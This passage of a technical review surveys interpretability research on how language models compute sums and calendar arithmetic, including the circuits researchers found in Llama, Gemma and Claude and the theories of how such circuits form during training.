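Patching eight directions at the last position, just before the MLP in layer 18, changed the starting month as intended in 93.4% of cases, and patching another eight changed the offset in 97.5%. Just after that MLP, patching the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but patching the answer itself now worked in 85.2% of cases. Much of the combining of the two inputs must therefore happen in this MLP. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain sums pointed to the same layer. In plain sums, however, patching one operand worked in only 62% to 64% of cases even before the MLP, so the model may have partly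 mixed the operands by then.

### Patching between sums and months

The same layer could still do different things in different tasks. To test this, Feucht and colleagues patched the activity for an answer from one task into another. As described earlier, patching from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February. The reverse patch goes from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model should then answer 14 if the activity represents a number, or February if the model has already computed the month.

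The model answered with the expected number in over 60% of cases, and the patch never made a month more likely. Sums that lead to the same month also gave different numbers. "Three months after June" gave 9 and "twelve months after September" gave 21, although both answers are September. So at this stage the activity represents the ordinary sum, and the model has not yet subtracted 12.

The 60% includes some answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the patched activity may not specify a hundreds digit, because month questions never need one.

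The reverse patch also helps explain the model's mistakes. "Twenty months after October" requires the sum 20+10=30, which corresponds to June. When the researchers patched from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the correct sum appeared in 63% of interventions. In those cases the adder had worked, and the model made the error when it converted the sum to a month. The researchers did not examine how the model does this conversion, so they could not explain why it fails.

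The results for weekdays were less clear. The researchers had expected Monday to count as 1, but patching into plain sums gave numbers four too high, as if Monday were 5. In another experiment, the results were most consistent when Saturday counted as 0. The researchers had no good explanation, but the two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 are at the same position on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, the three periods the model mainly uses for weekdays.

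### The 28 neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP whose output lay largely along the directions they had found for the answer. They found 28 for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the calendar tasks, except one for hours, were among the 28 for plain sums.

Setting the output of these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. When the researchers instead removed all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy was still 86%. Most of the new errors occurred when both operands were large, so the set of 28 probably lacks some neurons with long periods.

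Each neuron's activity rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow on their circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 arrow points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The period-10 arrow also points to 2, since 22 ends in 2.

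Two of the neurons track whether the sum is even or odd. Disabling only these two moved some of the probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Short periods therefore help separate neighbouring numbers, as they do in GPT-2-XL.

In Llama, each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the results. In the calendar tasks, one weighted sum responds to the starting point and the other to the offset in about 17 of the 28 neurons. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that the multiplication helps the MLP combine the inputs, because a neuron can then multiply a wave in one input by a wave in the other, the operation that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. In plain addition problems, both weighted sums respond to both operands in all 28 neurons.

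The researchers also tested the circles by steering. They trained probes on plain sums, then used the directions the probes found to change the sum inside calendar questions. In "four months after March", for example, the sum is 7, and moving every circle to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering worked in all the tasks, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where many of the researchers work, calls the account compelling but incomplete. The patches between tasks are better evidence because they use activity that the model itself produced.

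These findings come from one model and cover only questions that count forwards. The model might use other neurons for a question such as "what month is four months before July?"

### Adding an extra step from examples

Months and weekdays appear throughout ordinary text, so Llama had many chances to learn how they relate to numbers. A model can also attach a new step to addition when that step appears only in the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave language models examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3. A model that picks up the pattern should answer 7 instead of the usual 6.

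Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma-2 9B, Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 14B all picked up the pattern to some extent when tested with up to 32 examples, and they did better with more examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight. The right answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

The researchers traced the extra step in Gemma-2 9B by comparing these prompts with prompts whose examples were ordinary sums. They found three groups of attention heads:

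- Previous-token heads work at the answer in each example, where they attend to the "=" just before it. They probably record that the 3 in "1+1=3" differs from the 2 the model expected.
- Function induction heads work at the final "=", where they attend to the answers in the examples and retrieve the extra step.
- Consolidation heads in the last two layers appear to combine this with the rest of the information about the answer.

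The first two groups are arranged like an induction head and its partner in an earlier layer, but they retrieve an operation instead of a token.

To test the function induction heads, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of them with those from a run with ordinary examples. With 16 examples in the prompt, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer in 86% of cases. After the replacement, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had very little effect.

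This shows that the extra step depends on these heads, but not that the model adds first and then applies the step. The replacement outputs came from a run that was computing the ordinary sum, so they may have helped produce that sum. A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers added the outputs of nine heads from the off-by-one task to runs on prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which involve no addition. Together these outputs shifted the model's answer towards 4, so the heads can add one to a number that is not a sum.

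Different heads do different parts of this. For an input of 3, one head raises the score of 4, another raises the scores of all digits above 3, a third lowers the score of 3, and a fourth lowers the score of 2.

Ye and colleagues examined the adder in much less detail. They suggest that earlier layers produce a draft of the ordinary sum, but they did not trace the neurons that would do this. They ran the original search with only four examples per prompt, when the model was right just 33% of the time, and the circuit they found only partly met their tests for completeness. They found similar groups of heads in Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral, although the evidence for consolidation heads was weaker in Mistral.

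### Other tasks that use the same heads

Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the same six heads in four other tasks. In the first, the examples were off by two. In the second, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one. The third used a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the fourth was addition in base 8.

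In all four tasks, the model gave fewer altered answers and more ordinary ones. The heads therefore seem to shift various kinds of answers, not only sums. Some altered answers remained in the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other components must contribute there.

The extra step is more complicated in base-8 addition. Each column holds digits from 0 to 7, so 13+35 is 50 instead of 48. A model that adds in base 10 could leave some answers unchanged and correct the others. The researchers gave Gemma 100 problems of each type and recorded how often it made the right adjustment.

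| Sum of the units digits | Example | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Right adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 93 of 100 |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35 | 48 | 50 | 16 of 100 |
| 10 or more | 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 14 of 100 |

In the first row, the base-10 answer needs no adjustment. In the other rows, the model usually left both digits of the base-10 answer unchanged, and it always did so with the six heads disabled. This would be expected if the model adds in base 10 and then adjusts the result. As with months, the later step is less reliable than the addition.

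### The parts of an adder in Claude

A task that reuses an adder can use only part of it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59 through several partly separate paths.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It has up to 30 million features, few of which are active on any one token. A feature is often easier to interpret than a neuron because it tends to respond to one thing, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which shows the features active in a particular prompt and how strongly each one affects the others and the answer.

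In the graph for 36+59, one path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which supports answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate, with varying precision, that the sum is near 92, and together with the last-digit path they identify 95.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is an example of what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. The model needs such an intermediate step because of a limit on features that add up their inputs and become active when the total is above zero. Suppose that a feature were active for every pair of digits with a sum of 5. If f(a, b) is its total input for a+b, then

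f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because each side contains the same four contributions. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. No single feature of this kind can therefore detect a sum of 5 directly from the operands. This argument does not cover Llama's neurons, which multiply two weighted sums.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of groups of features. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units column. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given 92, so the exact answers are hard to interpret. Reversing the rough estimates of the operands weakened the paths for size without affecting the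 last digit.

Ameisen and colleagues also examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers, which fits the view of arithmetic as a collection of heuristics. The model handles size and last digit separately, which also resembles the clock account, but some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not correspond to waves.

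Llama's extra answers of 114 make more sense if its adder is similarly divided. A month question could give the adder what it needs to compute the last two digits but not the hundreds digit. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two models may split up addition differently.

Attribution graphs keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so they show what information each head moves but not why it attends to that position. For a question such as "c=8, 6+c=", the graph could show 8 reaching the adder, but not how the model found the value of c. The transcoder reproduces the MLP layers imperfectly, so the researchers check its graphs by intervening on the model itself.

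### Sums in digits, words and code

Even plain addition can require conversion if the numbers are written as words. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*).

To find the MLP neurons that mattered in each format, they compared problems such as 44+22 and 44−22 and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affected the model's choice between the answers it gave to the two problems. Using the model's answers instead of the correct ones let them study formats in which the model was usually wrong. The circuit for each format consisted of the top 1% of neurons by estimated effect. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either.

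| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that two circuits of equal size share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would overlap by only about 0.005. The formats therefore share many more neurons than chance would produce, but most neurons in each circuit are not shared.

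The last column shows that models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit tended to be more accurate in English. These correlations are rather uncertain because they are based on only 13 models.

The pattern also held for individual problems. When problems were written in words, most models used their digit circuits more on the ones they solved than on the ones they got wrong. Accuracy was close to zero when the digit circuit was hardly involved, but strong involvement did not guarantee a correct answer. A failure to convert "forty-four" into the right number would produce this pattern, because it would leave the adder without usable input. A model that converts the number correctly can still make a mistake later.

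de Varda and colleagues compared this measure with other ways of predicting which answers Llama-3.1-8B would get right. It did at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples. However, the model's uncertainty about its next token was a slightly better predictor in English and a clearly better one in the other two languages. In Spanish, uncertainty accounted for 20.4% of the variation in correctness and use of the digit circuit for 5.3%. The circuit measure still added some information in all three languages. The researchers say that they have no theory of why it works, and they did not identify the computation these neurons perform.

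Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, emphasize what the formats share more. They compared symbolic sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models. They looked only at the later layers and ranked neurons by their effect on the answer. The overlap among the three formats was highest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as they included more, so the neurons with the largest effect are the most likely to be shared. The shared neurons also tended to follow the same kinds of heuristic in every format.

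The two studies selected their prompts differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Naganna and colleagues identified neurons only from problems the model had answered correctly. De Varda and colleagues included wrong answers, which were the majority in all three languages. If a model often fails before it uses its adder, averaging over those failures would reduce the overlap.

Naganna and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that the model fails when this circuit is in the wrong state.

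The repair shows that the later layers can use the shared neurons' output in either format. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the original failure, because the copied activity came from a run on the same two numbers and already contained information about the right answer. The failed run might have lost one of the operands before these neurons became active. Copying only the operands would better test whether the circuit could do the addition itself.

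### What reuse reveals about training

Tasks in Llama could have come to share a circuit in at least three ways, and the shared circuit alone is not enough to tell which one occurred. For each possibility, the table lists the results to expect if researchers disabled the 28 neurons at earlier checkpoints.

| History | Effect of disabling the neurons during training |
|---|---|
| The adder formed first, and the calendar tasks connected to it later | Harms plain sums before the model can answer month questions |
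| The tasks shaped the same neurons together | Begins to harm sums and month questions at about the same time |
| Separate circuits formed and later merged | At first harms sums but not the month questions that the model can already answer |

Under any of the three histories, researchers could patch 14 from a sum into a month question and back again, and ablations would give the same results. Both methods show what the finished model's computation depends on when it runs, so they can't show the order in which training built its parts.

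Llama's adder uses periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. It is unlikely to have developed from month questions alone, because nothing obvious about those questions would produce these periods. But joint training on numbers and month questions could produce them if numbers appear in many more contexts than month questions do.

The number of neurons is an even weaker clue. The 16 neurons used for months are all among the 28 used for plain sums, so the calendar task could have connected to part of a larger adder. But the month questions involve sums of at most 36, while the plain sums go up to 200, so months would need fewer of the neurons with long periods whichever task the model learned first.

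Goodfire argues that training favours reuse because a network has a limited number of parameters. This is a plausible reason for different tasks to share neurons, but it doesn't show how the sharing began. Training could save parameters by connecting new tasks to an existing adder, developing one adder for several tasks or merging two adders that formed separately.

In small networks, the finished circuit is not enough to identify how it developed. In the models of Quirke and colleagues, the same components served both addition and subtraction whether training started from a working adder or from random weights. Exoo and colleagues could establish that an adder formed before it received retrieved variables only because they had followed the network through training.

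A model may also never have been trained on the combined task. In the case of off-by-one addition, examples such as 1+1=3 are probably very rare in training text, and the heads that add the extra step also shift letters. The connection could therefore depend on general mechanisms that the model learned for other purposes. Similarly, Llama might have learned from written dates to treat August as 8, then used that ability when a question asked it to count months. In that case, it might never have specifically learned to connect months to the adder.

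None of these studies included earlier checkpoints of the models. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on single-step tasks before multi-step ones might encourage the kind of mechanism they found, but did not test this. To distinguish the histories in Llama, researchers would need to repeat the patches between sums and months on checkpoints from before and after a model learned each task.

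## Why the assembly of these circuits is not yet understood

A full theory of assembly would predict which parts of an addition circuit form first, when they start working together, and which heads and neurons they end up in. No existing theory does all of this for addition. The two most general accounts come from studies of other circuits, and they differ on whether a circuit's parts can form before the whole circuit is useful.

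### Parts that form early and join later

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) examines how Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, predicts German text. One neuron in layer 3 distinguishes German from English. Neurons in later layers recognise common German trigrams, which are sequences of three tokens, and raise the score of the token that completes them. In the fully trained model, they do this only if the German neuron is active.

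The German neuron and the ability to complete the trigrams both appeared around checkpoint 10, but at first they worked independently. The researchers tested this by fixing the neuron at its average activation on English text. Before checkpoint 30, this hardly changed the loss on the trigrams. The effect then grew gradually until the ablation more than doubled that loss.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, meaning a circuit made of existing parts. In their account, each part must be useful by itself. The German neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens, and the model could complete the trigrams without it. Training can therefore build and keep both parts before anything connects them.

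It is less clear why the parts join, because the loss on the trigrams barely improved while the connection formed. The researchers suspect that the German neuron keeps unrelated text from partly activating the trigram neurons. If so, a test on German trigrams would miss much of the benefit, which would appear on the unrelated text. The researchers selected the 189 trigrams because they depend strongly on the German neuron, so the study doesn't show how common such circuits are. Both parts may have appeared at the same time simply because the learning rate was still rising.

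Under this account, a model like Llama could start using its adder for calendar questions without answering them more accurately. If the model had already memorised that six months after August is February, the new connection would change how it found the answer without changing the answer. Researchers could detect the change by disabling the adder at successive checkpoints, but not by measuring accuracy alone.

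### Parts that must align all at once

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, compares the formation of a circuit to nucleation, in which a crystal starts to grow once enough particles happen to line up. Each random batch of training examples shifts the weights slightly, and the account treats these shifts as repeated attempts to form the circuit. It has three main premises:

- Training rewards a circuit only when all its missing parts are in place at once, so partial progress does not accumulate.
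- The parts fall into place independently of one another.
- Training is random enough for the mathematics of rare events to apply, which nobody has proved for transformers.

Suppose a circuit is missing three parts, and each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of producing each part. All three would appear together in one attempt out of 1,000 on average. If training could keep each part as soon as it appeared, all three would be in place after about 18 attempts on average.

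The full formula for the rate of formation is

J = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−βK) − D

where N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, ν is the frequency of attempts, and K is the number of missing parts. The term σ(c) depends on c, the share of relevant examples in the training data, and D is the rate at which circuits break down. In the invented example, e^(−β) is 1/10.

The formula predicts that the wait depends on how many parts are missing, not on how many the circuit has in total. Dong tested this with a task in which a small transformer reads a string of bits and outputs whether the number of 1s in K particular positions is odd or even. This is addition modulo 2, and knowing all but one of those K bits doesn't help predict the answer. Some of the networks had already learned versions of the task with fewer bits, so they started with some of the parts.

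| Parts in the circuit | Already built | Missing | Median steps to form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6,225 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5,412 |

The waits are similar, as predicted, but the estimates are imprecise. The uncertainty ranges for all three include everything from 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

In another version of the experiment, with ordinary numbers, the network had to add the previous K tokens modulo 64, but it could get the answer without computing the full sum. With K=3, the sequence 5, 9, 2, 16 continues with 9+2+16=27. Because 16 is 5+9+2, 2×16−5 also gives 27, and this shortcut needs only two tokens however large K is. Networks learned the true sum for K=2 but the shortcut for larger K, so Dong withdrew those runs as measurements of how the wait grows with the number of parts.

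Evidence also comes from Pythia models, where disabling one head of a circuit left a median of 17% of the ability across 32 cases covering seven abilities. A circuit with partial credit should have kept between 50% and 83%. This shows that the finished circuits need all their parts, but it is only weak evidence of how they formed during training. Dong counted a head as a part only if the ability depended on that head individually, so this selection explains some of the result. A finished circuit can also depend on a part that formed earlier for another purpose. For example, Exoo and colleagues' network needs its adder to answer b+19, although the adder formed first.

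The account's best result is a prediction of timing. In five Pythia models, induction heads took about 1.24 times as many training steps to appear as the previous-token heads they rely on. Dong fixed this ratio in advance and used it to predict when induction would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5%. However, this does not distinguish nucleation from other accounts in which one part waits for another, since those could also produce a steady ratio. All these results come from a single-author preprint.

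### When an adder earns its own training signal

The premise that partial progress does not accumulate is false when the training data includes plain sums. In Exoo and colleagues' network, the adder reduced the loss on plain sums before the network could retrieve the value of b, so training built the adder and kept it. Their theorem also suggests that an existing adder makes the lookup easier to learn, so the premise that the two are learned independently looks doubtful in this case.

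Dong accepts that parts with their own uses form early, and applies the premise only to the final step, when the remaining parts must align. The two accounts could then describe different stages, with separate uses explaining how the parts form and nucleation explaining how they join. This would fit the measured waiting times. In the parity task, one more part made the wait over 11 times longer, but the timing ratio in Pythia implies that an extra part lengthens it by only about a quarter. Dong interprets the small increase as a sign that most of the circuit has already formed in real models by the final step.

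Neither account fully matches what Exoo and colleagues saw.

| | German trigrams | Nucleation | Variable lookup and addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | Both parts are useful alone | The missing parts are useless alone | The adder is useful and the lookup is partly in place |
| Joining | Gradual | Sudden, after a wait | Mostly within about 100 steps |
| Effect | Little change in loss | The ability appears | Accuracy on sums with variables rises sharply |

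The jump in accuracy came with two changes, collecting the variable's tag at "=" and matching it in layer 2. Each is of little use without the other, which fits nucleation. But tags already matched slightly before the jump, and the two changes could reinforce each other. Such feedback can produce a sudden jump without a lucky coincidence.

Exoo and colleagues report only two runs, but repeating the training from many random starts could distinguish the two explanations. Lucky coincidences would make the waits vary widely, with many short and a few very long, whereas steady feedback should make them more similar. Dong found both patterns in small networks, depending on how hard the parts were to align.

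The addition circuit also seems to form without relying on luck. Knowing one operand of a modular sum reveals nothing about the answer, so a network gains nothing by using only one. Yet in He and colleagues' equations, well-aligned waves grow steadily from their starting sizes. Nanda and colleagues used every training sum in each step, so their network could not have found the circuit through random variation between batches. The output can therefore stay wrong until every part of the circuit is in place, even though the circuit has been developing steadily.

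### When the parts change but the ability remains

Both accounts are easiest to test if a circuit keeps the same parts after it forms. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) searched for induction heads separately at each of up to ten checkpoints in three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu tested the models on random tokens with one repeated, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position. Xu then compared the heads present when induction first appeared with those present at the end, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one.

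| Model | Overlap | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.33 | Some early heads dropped out and others joined |
| OLMo 1B | 0.33 | Heads joined and none dropped out |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.29 | Some early heads dropped out and others joined |

The same low overlap can mean that a circuit replaced its heads or, as in OLMo, only added new ones. When Xu varied the threshold, the overlap also changed, ranging from 0.2 to 0.5.

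Ablation shows that a head can stop passing the test and still matter. In OLMoE, one of the strongest early heads no longer showed the induction pattern at the end of training, but disabling it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. It had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, a step that induction needs. In Pythia, disabling the heads that later stopped passing the test lowered accuracy by 10.2 points when induction first appeared, but had no effect at the end. By then, these heads attended mostly to the first token, whatever it was. These final effects are hard to measure precisely, because accuracy on the artificial test was only 4% to 5% at that point.

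A circuit can also keep many of its neurons while changing the attention head that connects them. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model got 99.0% of such cases right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried the grammatical number of "keys" to the last position. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important.

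Many neurons that had worked with the main early head gradually switched to the new one. At step 18,000, 21 neurons at the subject's position were enough to produce about half of the effect, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. The circuit was therefore largely the same throughout if identified by these neurons, but not if identified by its main head. None of ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random starts had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, widely spread circuit acts as a scaffold for a smaller one, but they have no tested explanation.

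*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a similar shift among three heads in one layer. By step 32,000, removing either of the two heads that had contributed early improved the result. Other circuits may not behave this way. Kendiukhov describes research in which the layout of circuits for newly learned facts changes rapidly at first, then stays stable while training refines the circuits.

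### How tracing a finished circuit backwards can mislead

Suppose researchers find that an addition circuit in a finished model depends on two heads, A and C, and then look for those heads at earlier checkpoints. Suppose also that a different head, B, performed C's function earlier in training.

| Step | Accuracy of the whole model | Heads doing the work | Accuracy with only A and C working | Accuracy with A and C disabled |
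|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | None | 2% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 90% | A and B | 2% | 2% |
| 40,000 | 90% | A and C | 90% | 2% |

The circuit formed between steps 5,000 and 10,000, but researchers who test whether A and C are sufficient will conclude that it formed after step 10,000. Disabling A and C gives the right date because A was already necessary, but it wrongly suggests that C was already necessary too. If C and a new head, D, had replaced both early heads, disabling the final pair would also have given the wrong date. In the table, the early and final pairs share one of their three distinct heads, about the same overlap as in Xu's models.

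Searching for the circuit separately at each checkpoint avoids this mistake. By doing this with Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons that had mattered earlier in training but were not in the final set.

Searching for the circuit again does not settle whether components A and B form the same circuit as A and C. That depends on whether a circuit is defined by its particular components, in which case one circuit has replaced another, or by what those components do, in which case the same circuit has changed components. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) uses the second definition, because the highest-ranked heads changed while a circuit was forming but the relation between their roles did not.

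Researchers could track an adder by its role by patching in a different sum at each checkpoint and checking whether the answer changes to match. They could then find the adder even if it moved within the network. But the clock and pizza algorithms have the same role, so a network that switched from one to the other would appear unchanged. Whether a change in training counts as formation, growth or neither therefore depends on how researchers define a circuit.

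### The gap between small theories and large models

The mathematical accounts of how these circuits assemble cover networks much simpler than a language model. The theories of frequency selection mostly concern networks with one hidden layer, and Exoo and colleagues' theorem about a single training step assumes that the adder and the variable tags are already in place. Dong proves some results for a model with one layer of attention, but that model is given the task each token belongs to. None of these proofs covers a transformer that has to develop number representations, an adder and a lookup circuit together.

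Large models have the opposite problem, because researchers can study only the checkpoints that developers saved. Pythia has 154 checkpoints over 143,000 steps, an average of more than 900 steps apart, so a change that took 100 steps would usually fall between two of them. OLMo 1B's first published checkpoint comes after two billion tokens of training, and OLMoE's comes after 20 billion. OLMoE already had induction heads by then, so its public checkpoints don't show them forming.

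Addition is harder to follow than induction or grammar because models learn it later. The Pythia-410M models reached a median accuracy of 96.9% on verb agreement by step 2,000, whereas the much larger Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions right by the end of training. Li and Subramani found that OLMo-2-1B added at near-chance accuracy for most of the first stage of training. During that time, ablations could not show whether parts of an adder were already present. Models that add well are often larger, so searching for the circuit again at every checkpoint takes more work. Kendiukhov lists scale and automation among the main challenges for the field.

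Even measuring the probability of the right answer would miss a part of the circuit that doesn't affect that probability until the other parts are ready. Testing each part separately would be more useful, for example by patching number representations into the later layers or asking the model to retrieve a variable without adding it.

### Whether data order and signal strength are enough

There is good evidence that the training data predict much of what a network will learn and in what order. Kunin and colleagues' networks learned stronger frequencies first, and correlational matching explains why Zhao and colleagues' networks learned the thousands digit before the units digit. One could therefore argue that a general theory of assembly is unnecessary.

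The share of relevant examples can also determine whether a circuit forms. Dong continued training Pythia-70M on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages, which induction helps predict. Induction appeared in none of 12 runs when these passages made up 26% of the mixture or less, but in four of five runs at 28%. Larger batches did not help when the share was too low, even though they contained more repeated passages in total.

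The order of training examples can affect what a network learns. In *What Should Data Teach?*, training on examples in one particular order gave better predictions on mathematics and code than training on the same examples mixed together, though not on web text. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) calls this influence the "ordering channel" and argues that it is strongest while a particular feature is forming. Anyone who knew when an addition circuit was forming could presumably order the examples to help it form.

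Knowing when an addition circuit is forming requires looking inside the network. The strength of a training signal depends partly on what the network can already do. When two numbers are added, the units digit of one doesn't help predict the units digit of the sum until the network also uses the units digit of the other. Likewise, b=17 helps the network compute b+19 only once it can use 17 in a sum. A list of training examples, even in order, doesn't show when these signals become available.

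In Dong's experiments, when Pythia-70M trained on ordinary text for 3,600 steps before the repeated passages began, induction did not appear in the next 4,400 steps. Without that delay, it appeared after about 500 steps. During the delay, the attention heads had settled into other patterns. Resetting the weights that determine where the heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in six of six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what they copy restored it in none. The validation loss had fallen smoothly throughout, with no sign of the problem.

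The data also don't explain which components come to perform a computation. In Exoo and colleagues' two runs, the model learned to add and to use variables in the same order, but at different steps, and different variables lagged behind in each run. In Pythia-1B, verb agreement was already accurate by step 2,000, and nothing about the task explains why a head in layer 13 took over from those in layer 15 during the next 16,000 steps.
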